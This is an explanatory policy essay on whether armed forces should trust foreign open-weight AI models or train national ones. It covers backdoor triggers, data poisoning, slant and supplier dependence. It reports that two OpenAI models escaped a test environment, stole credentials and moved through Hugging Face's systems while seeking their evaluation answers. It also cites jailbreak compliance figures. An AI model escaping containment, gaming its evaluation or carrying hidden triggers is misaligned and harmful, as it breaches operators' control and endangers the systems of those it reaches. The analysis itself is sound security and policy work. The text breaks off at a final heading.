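# Distrust of foreign AI model weights and the demand for domestically trained models

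## Foreign model weights, military use and the argument for cheap restraint

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, come mostly from companies in the United States and China. Some of these companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish their models for anyone with suitable computers to download and run. A government that has never trained a model can therefore get one that is a few months behind the best on sale. Its armed forces may still refuse to build on it, because a foreign company, subject to a foreign government's laws, decided what went into it.

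The refusal to use foreign model weights matters for industrial policy, where the dispute is over whether a state needs to train its own model from scratch. It also matters for arms control, because some researchers want an international limit on AI training for fear of systems that nobody could control. Supporters of such a limit can argue that states would lose little by accepting it because they could still use the models that are already public, but this assumes that states would be willing to use them.

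### What a download contains

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. A training program sets the weights automatically. It starts them at random values, gives the model a passage with the continuation hidden, measures how far the model's prediction is from the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, from grammar and chemistry to the opinions in its training text, but nobody can read this directly from the numbers.

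Developers train a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or work in a particular language or trade. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what national AI capability can realistically mean, puts the cost of fitting an existing open-weight model to a national language or priority field at single-digit millions of dollars, and that of a training programme at the 2026 frontier at hundreds of millions. This is why some models with a national name are built on models pretrained abroad. Bulgaria's BgGPT, for instance, is Google's Gemma 2 with further training.

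Developers also differ in what they publish. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, distinguish the weights, the training data and the pipeline, meaning the code and settings that turn data into weights. OpenAI publishes none of these for its GPT-5 family. Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 and the French company Mistral's Mistral Large 3 come with weights only. A smaller group, including the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 and the American OLMo series, comes with all three. Most prominent releases include much less. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

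The buyer of an open-weight model can therefore run it, test its answers and train it further, but cannot look up what data it was trained on. A fully open release only partly solves this problem. Outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data, because two training runs on the same data do not produce identical weights, and very few organisations could afford to repeat a large run anyway. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust the developer about provenance.

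### A ministry on a closed network

Suppose a defence ministry downloads a foreign open-weight model to use on a network with no internet connection. Its technicians compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and compare it with the one the developer published. They then load the weights onto the ministry's own servers. Kimi K3 is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on sixty-four or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI models. The ministry fine-tunes the model on its own documents and uses it to summarise intelligence reports, plan supply movements and write code.

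Defence planners have had reasons to like this arrangement for some time. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a think-tank brief from before 2025, argued that the Pentagon could run open models on its own infrastructure, retune them with classified material and let several contractors compete to maintain them. The brief compares weights to the technical drawings for a helicopter. In a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion cheaper because it did not fully meet the Army's requirements for an open design. The Army chose a vendor that handed over the complete data needed for maintenance. An armed force that holds a model's weights can similarly change contractors.

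Local hosting removes two fears entirely. One is that the ministry's documents will be sent abroad. When a foreign company hosts the model on its own servers, it receives every question and attached file. On the closed network, they stay in the building. Zingg and colleagues consider the case of a model built by its developer to send data home, but even that model would have no outside connection to send it over.

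The other is remote shutdown. In June 2026 a US export order led the American company Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all users worldwide, and customers who depended on them had no remedy. An export order cannot disable a file on the ministry's own disks, so Woodward and Rogoyski describe open-weight models as a hedge that no producer government can turn off. But this protection depends on the ministry owning enough hardware to run the model. Many organisations cannot run large open-weight models themselves and use them through a cloud company, which can close their accounts.

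### What local hosting leaves in place

Three worries about foreign model weights remain even when the model runs on a closed network. They have different causes and require different evidence, though public debate often treats them as a single question of trust.

**Hidden behaviour.** A model may carry a backdoor, meaning that it works normally until a particular input, the trigger, makes it do something its user would not want. Isolation does not prevent this, because the trigger can arrive in material the ministry gives the model. A phrase in an intercepted message might cause the model to leave a unit out of a summary, or a comment in a software file might cause it to write code with an exploitable flaw. Besides the developer, Zingg and colleagues consider three possible culprits: a disloyal employee, an outsider who plants poisoned text on websites from which developers collect training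 data, and an impostor who passes off an altered copy of a well-known model as the original. The fingerprint check catches the impostor. Poisoned web pages threaten models trained at home as well as those trained abroad, so domestic training does not remove this risk. How easily an attacker can plant such behaviour and whether a user can find it are questions for experiment.

A model's answers may be slanted, meaning that they consistently favour one political or cultural view. Nobody has to intend this. It can come from the mixture of texts in pretraining, the judgements of the people who rated answers in post-training, or rules on permitted speech in the developer's country. If the ministry's analysts ask for background on a border dispute, a slanted model might habitually use one claimant's place names and its account of who moved first. Slant appears in ordinary use without a trigger,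 so a tester who asks enough of the right questions can measure it, whereas a backdoor may go undetected through any number of tests. The greater danger is that analysts stop noticing the slant, or that it affects subjects nobody thought to test.

**Supplier leverage.** The developer cannot take back the file, but it controls future versions. Zingg and colleagues divide digital sovereignty into control over existing systems and the capacity to develop new ones or source them without one-sided dependence. Open weights provide a good deal of that control but little of that capacity. The ministry can use its model indefinitely, but the model will fall behind as other developers improve theirs, and a foreign company or its government can decide to keep the next version private. Repairs are another source of dependence. Software companies fix most security holes by changing a few lines of code,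 but Zingg and colleagues find no comparably simple and reliable patch for a language model. The sure remedy is retraining from scratch, which the ministry wanted to avoid. Some developers also license their weights only for set purposes, which adds a legal constraint.

A foreign model can raise one of these three concerns without raising another. The ministry might have little fear of sabotage from a close ally's model but still depend on that ally's export policy. Answers from a rival's model might give the rival's version of history even if the model has no backdoor.

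### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

How much a ministry gives up by refusing one supplier's models depends on what other suppliers have published. As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a composite capability index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

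A ministry that will accept American weights but not Chinese ones gives up about three months of progress, the difference between those lags. That difference changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is greater.

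Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, a capability gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cyber operations, which matter more to armed forces than average capability across tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model on such tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

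Measuring a model's lag in months can understate how much less it can do. Woodward and Rogoyski relay a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3 from July 2026. One test simulated a corporate network where a full intrusion took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the intrusion in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models, which the assessors ran with their safeguards switched off. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty. A ministry might not notice the gap if it wanted help with routine staff work, but it would if it wanted a cyber weapon or a defence against one.

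According to Just Security, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and other developers have built more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. A ministry that buys from a domestic contractor may therefore need to ask who pretrained the underlying model.

### The restraint argument and the objection

The case that a limit on training would be cheap for states runs as follows.

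1. Capable models are already public, and any state with the hardware can download and run them.
2. An agreement to limit new training would let states go on using models that already exist.
3. A model that a state downloads serves it about as well as the model it would have trained.
4. A state that agrees to stop training therefore gives up little.

This numbered argument combines claims from several works, none of which makes the whole argument. The second premise comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty would prohibit training runs above a set size and preserve the use of current systems. Scher and colleagues defend this bargain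 on the ground that a race to superintelligence would be worse, but they do not call it cheap. They concede that it would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Woodward and Rogoyski come closest to the third premise when they conclude that states can secure their critical systems without owning frontier models, provided they have assured access to sufficient capability. They offer this as advice on where a smaller state should spend its money in a world with no treaty, and they warn that a trailing model gives a state a minimum level of capability but not parity with its adversaries. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) makes an earlier, related argument. It presents a mathematical model of technological rivalry in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries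 in return. Public weights look like a form of sharing that has already happened, although nobody published them as part of such a pact.

The objection attacks the third premise, and it too can be set out in steps.

1. A model is of use to an armed force only if the force is willing to build on it.
2. Some armed forces will not build on a foreign model, for fear of hidden behaviour, slant or supplier leverage.
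3. Without the agreement, some of the states concerned would train a model that their forces would use.
4. For those states, a public foreign model is no substitute for the one they would have trained, and the agreement costs them the difference.

This argument also combines points from separate sources. Woodward and Rogoyski list doubtful provenance among the drawbacks of relying on open weights, and Zingg and colleagues explain why a user cannot fully check a developer's account of a model. Both works discuss dependence on suppliers, not how much states would give up by signing a treaty.

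The second step of the objection is a claim about how armed forces behave. A ministry that rejects a model loses the use of it whether or not the model is sabotaged, so even unjustified distrust causes a loss. The loss would shrink if testing, further training or a supplier's guarantees could persuade the ministry to accept the model. The third step limits the objection to states that could train a model good enough for their forces to want and do not already have one, since a state that already had a trusted model would keep it under the agreement.

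## The case for training a national model from scratch

An armed force can refuse foreign model weights on suspicion alone. Some officials and researchers think the suspicion is reasonable, and a few believe that only a domestically pretrained model can remove it.

The full argument is that a defence establishment needs a model its own country trained from scratch, for four reasons. Weights do not show how their developer made them. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Post-training adjusts a model but does not replace the original pretraining, which nobody in the country carried out or fully understands. If the model fails in a crisis, or its developer stops publishing new versions, only people who have pretrained a model themselves can repair or replace it. Most of the calls for a national model have come from politicians, who do not all want the same thing, and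 most of the reasons have come from researchers.

### What officials mean by a model of their own

South Korea's science ministry runs a competition to produce a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks. According to DigitalToday, the ministry's guidance requires a domestic team to do everything from design to pretraining, and excludes models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud under this rule, although Naver had passed the performance tests. Naver had taken weights for its model's encoders, the components that turn images and sound into numbers, from open models including Alibaba's Qwen, and left them unchanged.

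Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that a team starting from an open model should have completely reset its weights and rebuilt them with data it had secured itself, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Commenting on the case, Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University told DigitalToday that a model meant for core national infrastructure must not carry a risk of technological dependence. But Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thought that a team with the right to modify and operate a model independently had no need to start from scratch.

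Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two grades of model in Russian law. The Russian developer of a "sovereign" model must control it at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole development cycle, including training and the initial coefficients. The developer of a "national" model may build on foreign open-source models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. The government will decide which uses to reserve for sovereign models, national models or both, so the law does not itself bar Chinese weights from sensitive work.

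In November 2025, President Vladimir Putin said that Russian specialists should supervise the training of the country's whole range of models at all stages, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. He tied the same demand to defence at a Kremlin meeting the following April, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the Russian bank and AI developer Sberbank, told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski of Reuters that Russia needed two or three original models for sensitive public services, and that "retrained foreign models" would not do.

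The French position is looser. On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. He said France should not depend on partners able to turn off its access to AI (Molle, 2026, *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*). According to China Daily, he also said that France needed to develop its own AI tools, just as it would not send its national archives to California. But Palantir sells software for combining and analysing data, and replacing it does not determine who pretrains any language model the new software uses. Three days later the French armed forces ministry declared defence AI an essential security interest. It wrote that it must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control any dependencies it accepts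 (Ministère des Armées, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle*). That wording leaves room for some foreign components.

In the United States, a similar complaint concerns American suppliers. *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) responds to a dispute in which Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its models and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Dees, a former US Army major general, objects that the Pentagon rents models whose training and testing are controlled by private companies, which gives a few companies an effective veto over their use. He wants open models that the government and its closest allies can control and audit, and suggests government-led development as one way to get them. On this view, a model from a domestic company is not enough, because the company may still refuse military uses.

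Lecornu's stated fear is loss of access, but a ministry that stores a model's weights on its own disks can keep using that version. Distrust of the weights themselves therefore needs a different justification.

### The argument from missing provenance

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), a paper by computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gives a detailed recent version of this argument, though it is not about defence. It represents a model's history as a graph. Each point is an artefact, such as a text collection or a set of weights, and each link is a computation that turns some artefacts into others. Pretraining links a text collection to a first set of weights, and fine-tuning links those weights and a smaller set of examples to a second set. Lin and colleagues call a model fully open and sovereign only if every point and link upstream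 of it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. An open-weight model fails this test, as does anything a ministry builds on it, because the developer published the weights but withheld what is upstream of them.

Without a model's training history, an organisation cannot check whether the training data met its own standards for licensing, privacy or quality, and it struggles to judge whether the model's behaviour fits its values. Lin and colleagues give the example of a Chinese model that denies the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A user who asks about the massacre will notice the denial. Lin and colleagues worry more about backdoors, which such a question would not expose.

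A ministry could respond by retraining the model until it passes every test. Lin and colleagues answer that passing tests for some unwanted behaviours does not prove that all the others are gone. If a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers, and a team running a million tests a second would need about four years to try them all. A fourth word would make the search 50,000 times longer. Researchers have methods that rely less on guessing, but experiments must determine how well they work.

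Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, applies the point to national security. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, notes that a 2017 law requires Chinese developers to support state intelligence work, and argues that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. Yet Fedasiuk proposes minimum security standards, disclosure of where base models were trained, and competitive American open models, rather than having each country pretrain its own. It is therefore possible to accept the whole argument about testing without concluding that a country should train a national model from scratch.

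In August 2026 the French deputy Marietta Karamanli raised this worry in a written question to the government about European projects for detecting cyber threats. In *IA et souveraineté européenne*, Karamanli (2026) complains that several of these projects now rely on models from outside Europe, whose parameters, training data and learning mechanisms no European authority audits or controls. Karamanli asks for models that Europeans can audit and trace, and for joint investment in sovereign defence AI.

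Pretraining a model at home would let a ministry correct the training data as well as keep a record of it. If engineers find that part of the data is unacceptable, they can remove it and train again. Lin and colleagues caution that the new model may not be as good, but the engineers will at least have dealt with the problem they identified. They can also search the training text to see whether the model could have memorised a fact it states or must have inferred it. If the model gave a strange account of a border dispute, they could look for the source in the same way. With foreign open weights, the ministry could only train the model against that answer and hope that the correction extended to related questions.

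Lin and colleagues count a model as sovereign if an organisation could rebuild it from public materials, whoever assembled them, so the original developer need not share the ministry's nationality. In one set of experiments, they start from weights that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had already trained, and they trust his description of the process without repeating it. Missing provenance is therefore an objection to weights-only releases, and publishing a foreign model with its data and code would answer much of it. A ministry would have to run the training itself only if it insisted on proof that the weights came from that data, and even then it could use a foreign recipe.

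### Repair, replacement and skills

The rest of the case is that adapting a foreign model may stop being enough for a ministry. If the developer stops releasing models, or its releases no longer suit the ministry, the ministry can go on fine-tuning the old version. But it cannot rebuild the model with a different data mixture, training objective or architecture, because the developer kept the materials those changes require. Lin and colleagues call this position a "dead end" for an organisation that has relied on other people's releases.

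Ending dependence on foreign models takes experience as well as data. The decisions behind a model, such as how its developers filtered the text and in what proportions they mixed it, are not visible in the finished product. Lin and colleagues argue that students learn to question these decisions by working through the whole process, and that they learn to tell a coding error from a difference in data or chance when they try and fail to reproduce a result. A ministry would want people with that training when a model it depended on went wrong, and it could not easily train them in the weeks after losing a supplier. Even an established team finds pretraining difficult. Taeyoon Kim, head of foundation models at the Korean operator SK Telecom, said in Fierce Network's *SK Telecom's AI model push offers a blueprint for telcos seeking sovereignty* that one of the biggest challenges was keeping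 large training runs stable, and getting good models out of them, with limited time and computing power.

Korean officials rely heavily on this reason. BizHankook reported that when Ryu explained Naver's elimination, he likened using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning experience. Ha Jung-woo, the minister-level vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, argued in August 2026 that export controls on the best models could return at any time and that the country must keep its own ability to make frontier models. But in The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026), he also calls for a review of whether the present programme remains viable and how it could narrow the gap with the leaders.

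France's nuclear programme is a precedent for building skills early. Lecornu (2024), then armed forces minister, compared the country's new defence AI agency to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle created in 1945. He tasked the agency with mastering AI so that France would not depend on other powers.

All this is a good reason to keep a pretraining team in practice, but a weaker reason to make the armed forces use its models. A state could train modest models to maintain the skill, use a stronger foreign model for daily work, and switch to its own models if it had to. Kim similarly advises other telecoms operators to use open models where they fit, gain experience of the whole process, and not assume that building from scratch is always the goal.

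Practice on small models may or may not prepare a team to train a large one. Project Greenhouse shows that a university group can pretrain a useful model with a handful of chips, but that model is a reranker, a small model that sorts search results by relevance. Lin and colleagues say it would be unrealistic for them to compete with industry in general reasoning or coding.

Pretraining also depends on foreign suppliers. In a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy argued that France must master its talent, electricity, computers and chips as well as its models. A state that trains on imported chips can keep using the ones it has, much as it can keep using downloaded weights, but it needs a foreign supplier for the next generation. Vedyakhin acknowledged that sanctions limit Russia's access to computing technology and that its gap with the leading countries would probably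 grow.

### Reasons that a safe foreign model would not satisfy

Governments and companies also want national models for reasons other than fear of sabotage. Kim cites the needs of the Korean language and domestic industry, as well as cost, as reasons for SK Telecom's programme. The Korean science ministry wants the country to become one of the world's top three in AI. France hopes to sell its military AI abroad as an alternative to American and Chinese technology, according to RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). Prestige is another reason. Vedyakhin described countries with their own language models as a new "nuclear club".

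Putin argues for domestic models on both security and cultural grounds. He described them as a matter of "value-based sovereignty" because language models can influence how people see the world. The new Russian law accordingly requires both grades of model to pass a check against traditional Russian moral values. A foreign model might fail this check even if it had no political slant.

Some of those making the security case also have a commercial interest in it. Sberbank is one of the two companies leading Russia's effort to build national models. Naver Cloud set up a defence unit in June 2026, less than five months after the science ministry found its model insufficiently independent. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) describes Naver Cloud's plan to offer the Korean armed forces a complete domestic platform. This interest does not make their arguments wrong, but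 it gives them a reason to define independence in terms their own products meet.

Governments fund national models for a mixture of reasons. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 expert workshop, attributes the demand for AI sovereignty mainly to a wish to manage dependence and to obtain AI suited to local conditions. A government that fully trusts foreign weights might still fund a national model to serve its language or industry. A national programme is therefore poor evidence that the country's armed forces would refuse a foreign model.

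### What the security case has to establish

To justify domestic pretraining on security grounds alone, supporters need to show that foreign weights pose a real risk, that testing and further training cannot reduce that risk to a level the ministry can accept, and that domestic pretraining does reduce it that far.

It is easier to show that sabotage is possible than that it is likely. Fedasiuk describes a legal duty that Beijing could use and a technique that would work, but cites no case in which Beijing has planted a backdoor in a published model. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that a well-made backdoor would go undetected, but by that reasoning a clean record could never count in a foreign model's favour.

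The claim about testing depends on the standard the ministry sets. If it demands a guarantee, no test will be enough and the experiments hardly matter. If it asks whether a tested foreign model is riskier than the alternatives, including a weaker domestic model or no model, detection rates and the consequences of mistakes become relevant. The officials calling for national models have seldom said which standard they mean.

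Supporters have given least attention to whether domestic pretraining would solve the problem. It rules out sabotage by a foreign developer, but not by a disloyal employee or an outsider who poisons web pages. A new team with little experience of filtering data might even be more vulnerable to poisoning. Training data can also be traced only so far. Lin and colleagues stop at widely used public datasets, one of them annotated by Microsoft, because following every text back to its author would be impractical. They leave open whether a model still counts as sovereign if another company's model wrote some of its training data. A ministry that pretrains on the usual public collections knows which files it used and can remove one and retrain, but its staff will have read only a tiny fraction of them.

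## The case for using foreign weights under conditions

A ministry that distrusts a foreign model has alternatives to training its own. Some researchers and companies hold that control matters more than origin, so a model from any country is safe enough if the ministry's own staff host, test and adapt it and can replace it. Others would reject a rival's model because of its origin but accept weights from a trusted supplier in an allied country or at home. Both groups think national pretraining is unnecessary, but they disagree about whether a Western ministry may run a Chinese model.

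### Running a model without training one

Woodward and Rogoyski divide sovereign AI into separate abilities with very different costs. One, which they call inference sovereignty, is the ability to run a capable model on computers under national control. (Inference is the computation a trained model does to produce an answer.) They estimate that a system serving government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate models.

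Training at the level of the leading companies costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of one to three billion dollars for a single leading model in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, whereas Isambard-AI, the main supercomputer in Britain's public AI capacity, uses about five. These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would make the two kinds of sovereignty similar in cost.

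An organisation can take the precautions that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend without having trained the model. They advise governments to store the weights locally and also keep enough hardware to serve them, because a hosting company can close its service as easily as a developer can. They recommend having at least two independent suppliers and an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly rehearsing the switch. They also want tight limits on what any model can access. In a ministry, that would mean giving the model only the credentials it needs for its task, keeping it on a separate part of the network, making its permissions easy to withdraw, and recording its actions in enough detail for staff to notice problems.

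CSIS also argued that to use a closed model in a secure system, the Pentagon might have to certify both the company that built the application and the company that developed the model. With an open model running in isolation, it might not need to certify the developer. CSIS compared such models to Linux, the open-source operating system whose derivatives already run Army smartphones and Navy warships. The comparison is only partly valid because programmers can read Linux's code and work out what each instruction does, but they cannot do this with weights.

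Supporters of national pretraining reply that a country needs people who can rebuild a model when it fails, but Woodward and Rogoyski would rather replace it. They argue that a state with little existing capability would spend scarce money on training that could be better used elsewhere in its defences, and would still end up behind. Better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build last year's model, but its adversaries may be using a newer one. Log analysis, code review and deciding which software flaws to fix first often do not need the best model.

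National programmes also still involve a good deal of foreign dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that about 70 percent of the projects in one sovereign AI index have at least one foreign partner, usually American. They conclude that dependent states most need the ability to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain.

This is a strong answer on cost but a weaker one on sabotage, because replacing a model works only if someone notices that it has gone wrong and someone else still publishes good models. Woodward and Rogoyski focus mainly on suppliers withdrawing access, and they do not show how much their conditions would reduce the risk of sabotage.

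### The letters of July 2026

The difference between hosting a model and depending on its developer became a lobbying issue in Washington after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

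On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for startups, wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the president's science adviser on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. Under the letter's third principle, as Woodward and Rogoyski report it, a government may set stricter security and procurement requirements for models that an entity in an adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or operates remotely. Under the same principle, an organisation that hosts or fine-tunes public weights at home should not face those requirements unless the foreign party keeps some control, has remote access or can see the data.

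The distinction is clear for a startup choosing between a Chinese company's online service and a downloaded copy of the same model, but less clear for a ministry. Kimi K3 falls into the letter's stricter category because a Chinese company developed it, yet a ministry running it on a closed network would meet the conditions for the lighter one. The signatories were mainly defending commercial use, and they accepted that government and critical infrastructure could need more caution. Their letter therefore supports the general idea that how a model is hosted changes the risk, but it does not settle what an armed force should do.

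The association also wrote that most users would access the largest models through specialised hosting companies, even when the weights are public. Those companies can check the model, log its use and limit the rate of requests. A ministry running a model on a closed network would have to do this itself.

Two days later a much larger group published a second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training one from scratch, keep control of their data, and avoid dependence on a single provider. They accept that nobody can recall weights after publication and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they consider closed models risky too, because closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and a handful of providers would become single points of failure.

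The second letter does not mention China, so a company could sign whether it wants to keep using Kimi K3 or wants American open-weight models to displace it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August. That number shows wide support for publishing weights, but it is little evidence of how many of the companies would trust Chinese ones.

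### A Chinese model in an American company's defence

Both letters appeared within days of a security breach at Hugging Face that supporters of open weights soon cited. In mid-July an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's internal systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between several of its computing clusters over a weekend. The security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

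The team first sent the material, which included real attack commands and malicious code, to leading models through their developers' online services. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

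Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. Soon after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, which had escaped a test environment and were trying to find the answers to their evaluation.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, concludes that policymakers should not sort models into good and bad by country of origin. An American company's models had carried out the attack, other American models had refused to help with the defence, and a Chinese model had helped. A ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but wants governments to weigh that risk against the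 use in question. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that OpenAI's failure was one of containment. The models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment that the company wrongly believed was isolated, and their domestic origin did not prevent the attack.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model ready on one's own hardware, as the company recommends, but weaker evidence for using a Chinese one. The company's disclosure describes trying hosted models and then GLM-5.2, but does not mention an American open-weight model failing at the same task. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the incident as a reason to loosen the restrictions on American models. If American companies loosened them for trusted investigators, a company in Hugging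 Face's position might need GLM-5.2 only to keep its data on its own hardware.

A ministry could also face more risk than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face used the model to read records of a past attack, not to choose targets or write weapons software, and engineers could check its findings against the log. China also turned out not to be behind that attack. A ministry investigating an intrusion by Chinese intelligence would have more reason to fear that a Chinese model might overlook some of the evidence. Hugging Face advises defenders to have their model "vetted and ready" before an incident, which assumes that they can vet it well enough.

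### Choosing a trusted supplier

Even if no test can rule out every hidden trigger, a ministry can ask who had the opportunity and motive to plant one. Under the trusted-supplier argument, the ministry uses its knowledge of a developer's legal and political position to make up for what it cannot learn from the weights.

Fedasiuk rests this argument largely on the Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes other Chinese rules that require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Developers must also pass a security assessment before they release AI products to the public. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the ruling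 party's requests. Cory (2026), in *Nigel Cory Testimony*, adds that no independent court can review the Chinese state's access to data and that no transparency rule would reveal it.

Much of this evidence concerns data, which a model on a closed network does not send to its developer. State access to parameters also matters less once the developer has published them. The remaining danger with downloaded weights is that officials could make a developer alter a model before release and keep quiet about it.

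American companies also face government pressure, but they are freer to resist it, as Anthropic did when it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. An ally might find this somewhat reassuring, since a company that can refuse its own government is harder to enlist in secret sabotage. But the refusal would worry an ally that wanted to use the models for one of the prohibited purposes.

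Remler also argues that Chinese models can do harm even if Beijing doesn't intend it, through security flaws, ideological content and growing dependence. For example, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. That would be a serious weakness in a system that reads hostile material. But testers can measure it, and a later Chinese model may not have it, so it is a better reason to test each model than to reject all models from one country.

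Weak safeguards can even be useful. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would examine malicious code, and found that GLM-5.2 would do so. Fedasiuk, however, considers permissiveness a danger because criminals can exploit it, and cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaking methods, against 8 percent for comparable American models.

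The proposed alternative is an open-weight model from the United States or an ally. Marks (2026), a retired major general who commanded the US Army Intelligence Center, makes the military case for this in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*. He argues that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network with a single point of failure, and that depending on a closed model's provider creates one. Marks accepts nearly all of the control argument, but wants the United States to speed up work on open models "built on democratic values" for itself and its allies.

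Fedasiuk likewise thinks that restricting Chinese models will achieve little unless America offers something as cheap and as good. The US government has begun a programme to export packages of American AI, including one initiative that adds partner countries' own AI companies to the package. A Brookings commentary opposes a ban and says that claims of a security threat from Chinese models usually come with little or no evidence, but it also calls for American open-weight models that match the best Chinese ones. If such models existed, a ministry could refuse Chinese weights while losing almost no performance.

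Supporters of this view can argue that training from scratch means paying to remove a risk that a friendly developer does not pose. An ally has less motive to sabotage the ministry, and its models are already available. If the ministry wants to inspect the training data, it can choose a fully open model such as America's OLMo or Switzerland's Apertus. Allies could also train a model jointly.

The reply is less persuasive on supplier leverage, since even a trusted ally can withhold its next model. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) studied products that companies sell as "sovereign AI" and found that buyers of the American ones often still depend on American companies, only in a different way. Local firms' products are usually built on foreign technology too, and most of those that adapt a model to a local language start from American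 open weights. In practice, buyers have accepted dependence on a supplier they trust, or at least on one they cannot easily avoid.

### Commercial interests

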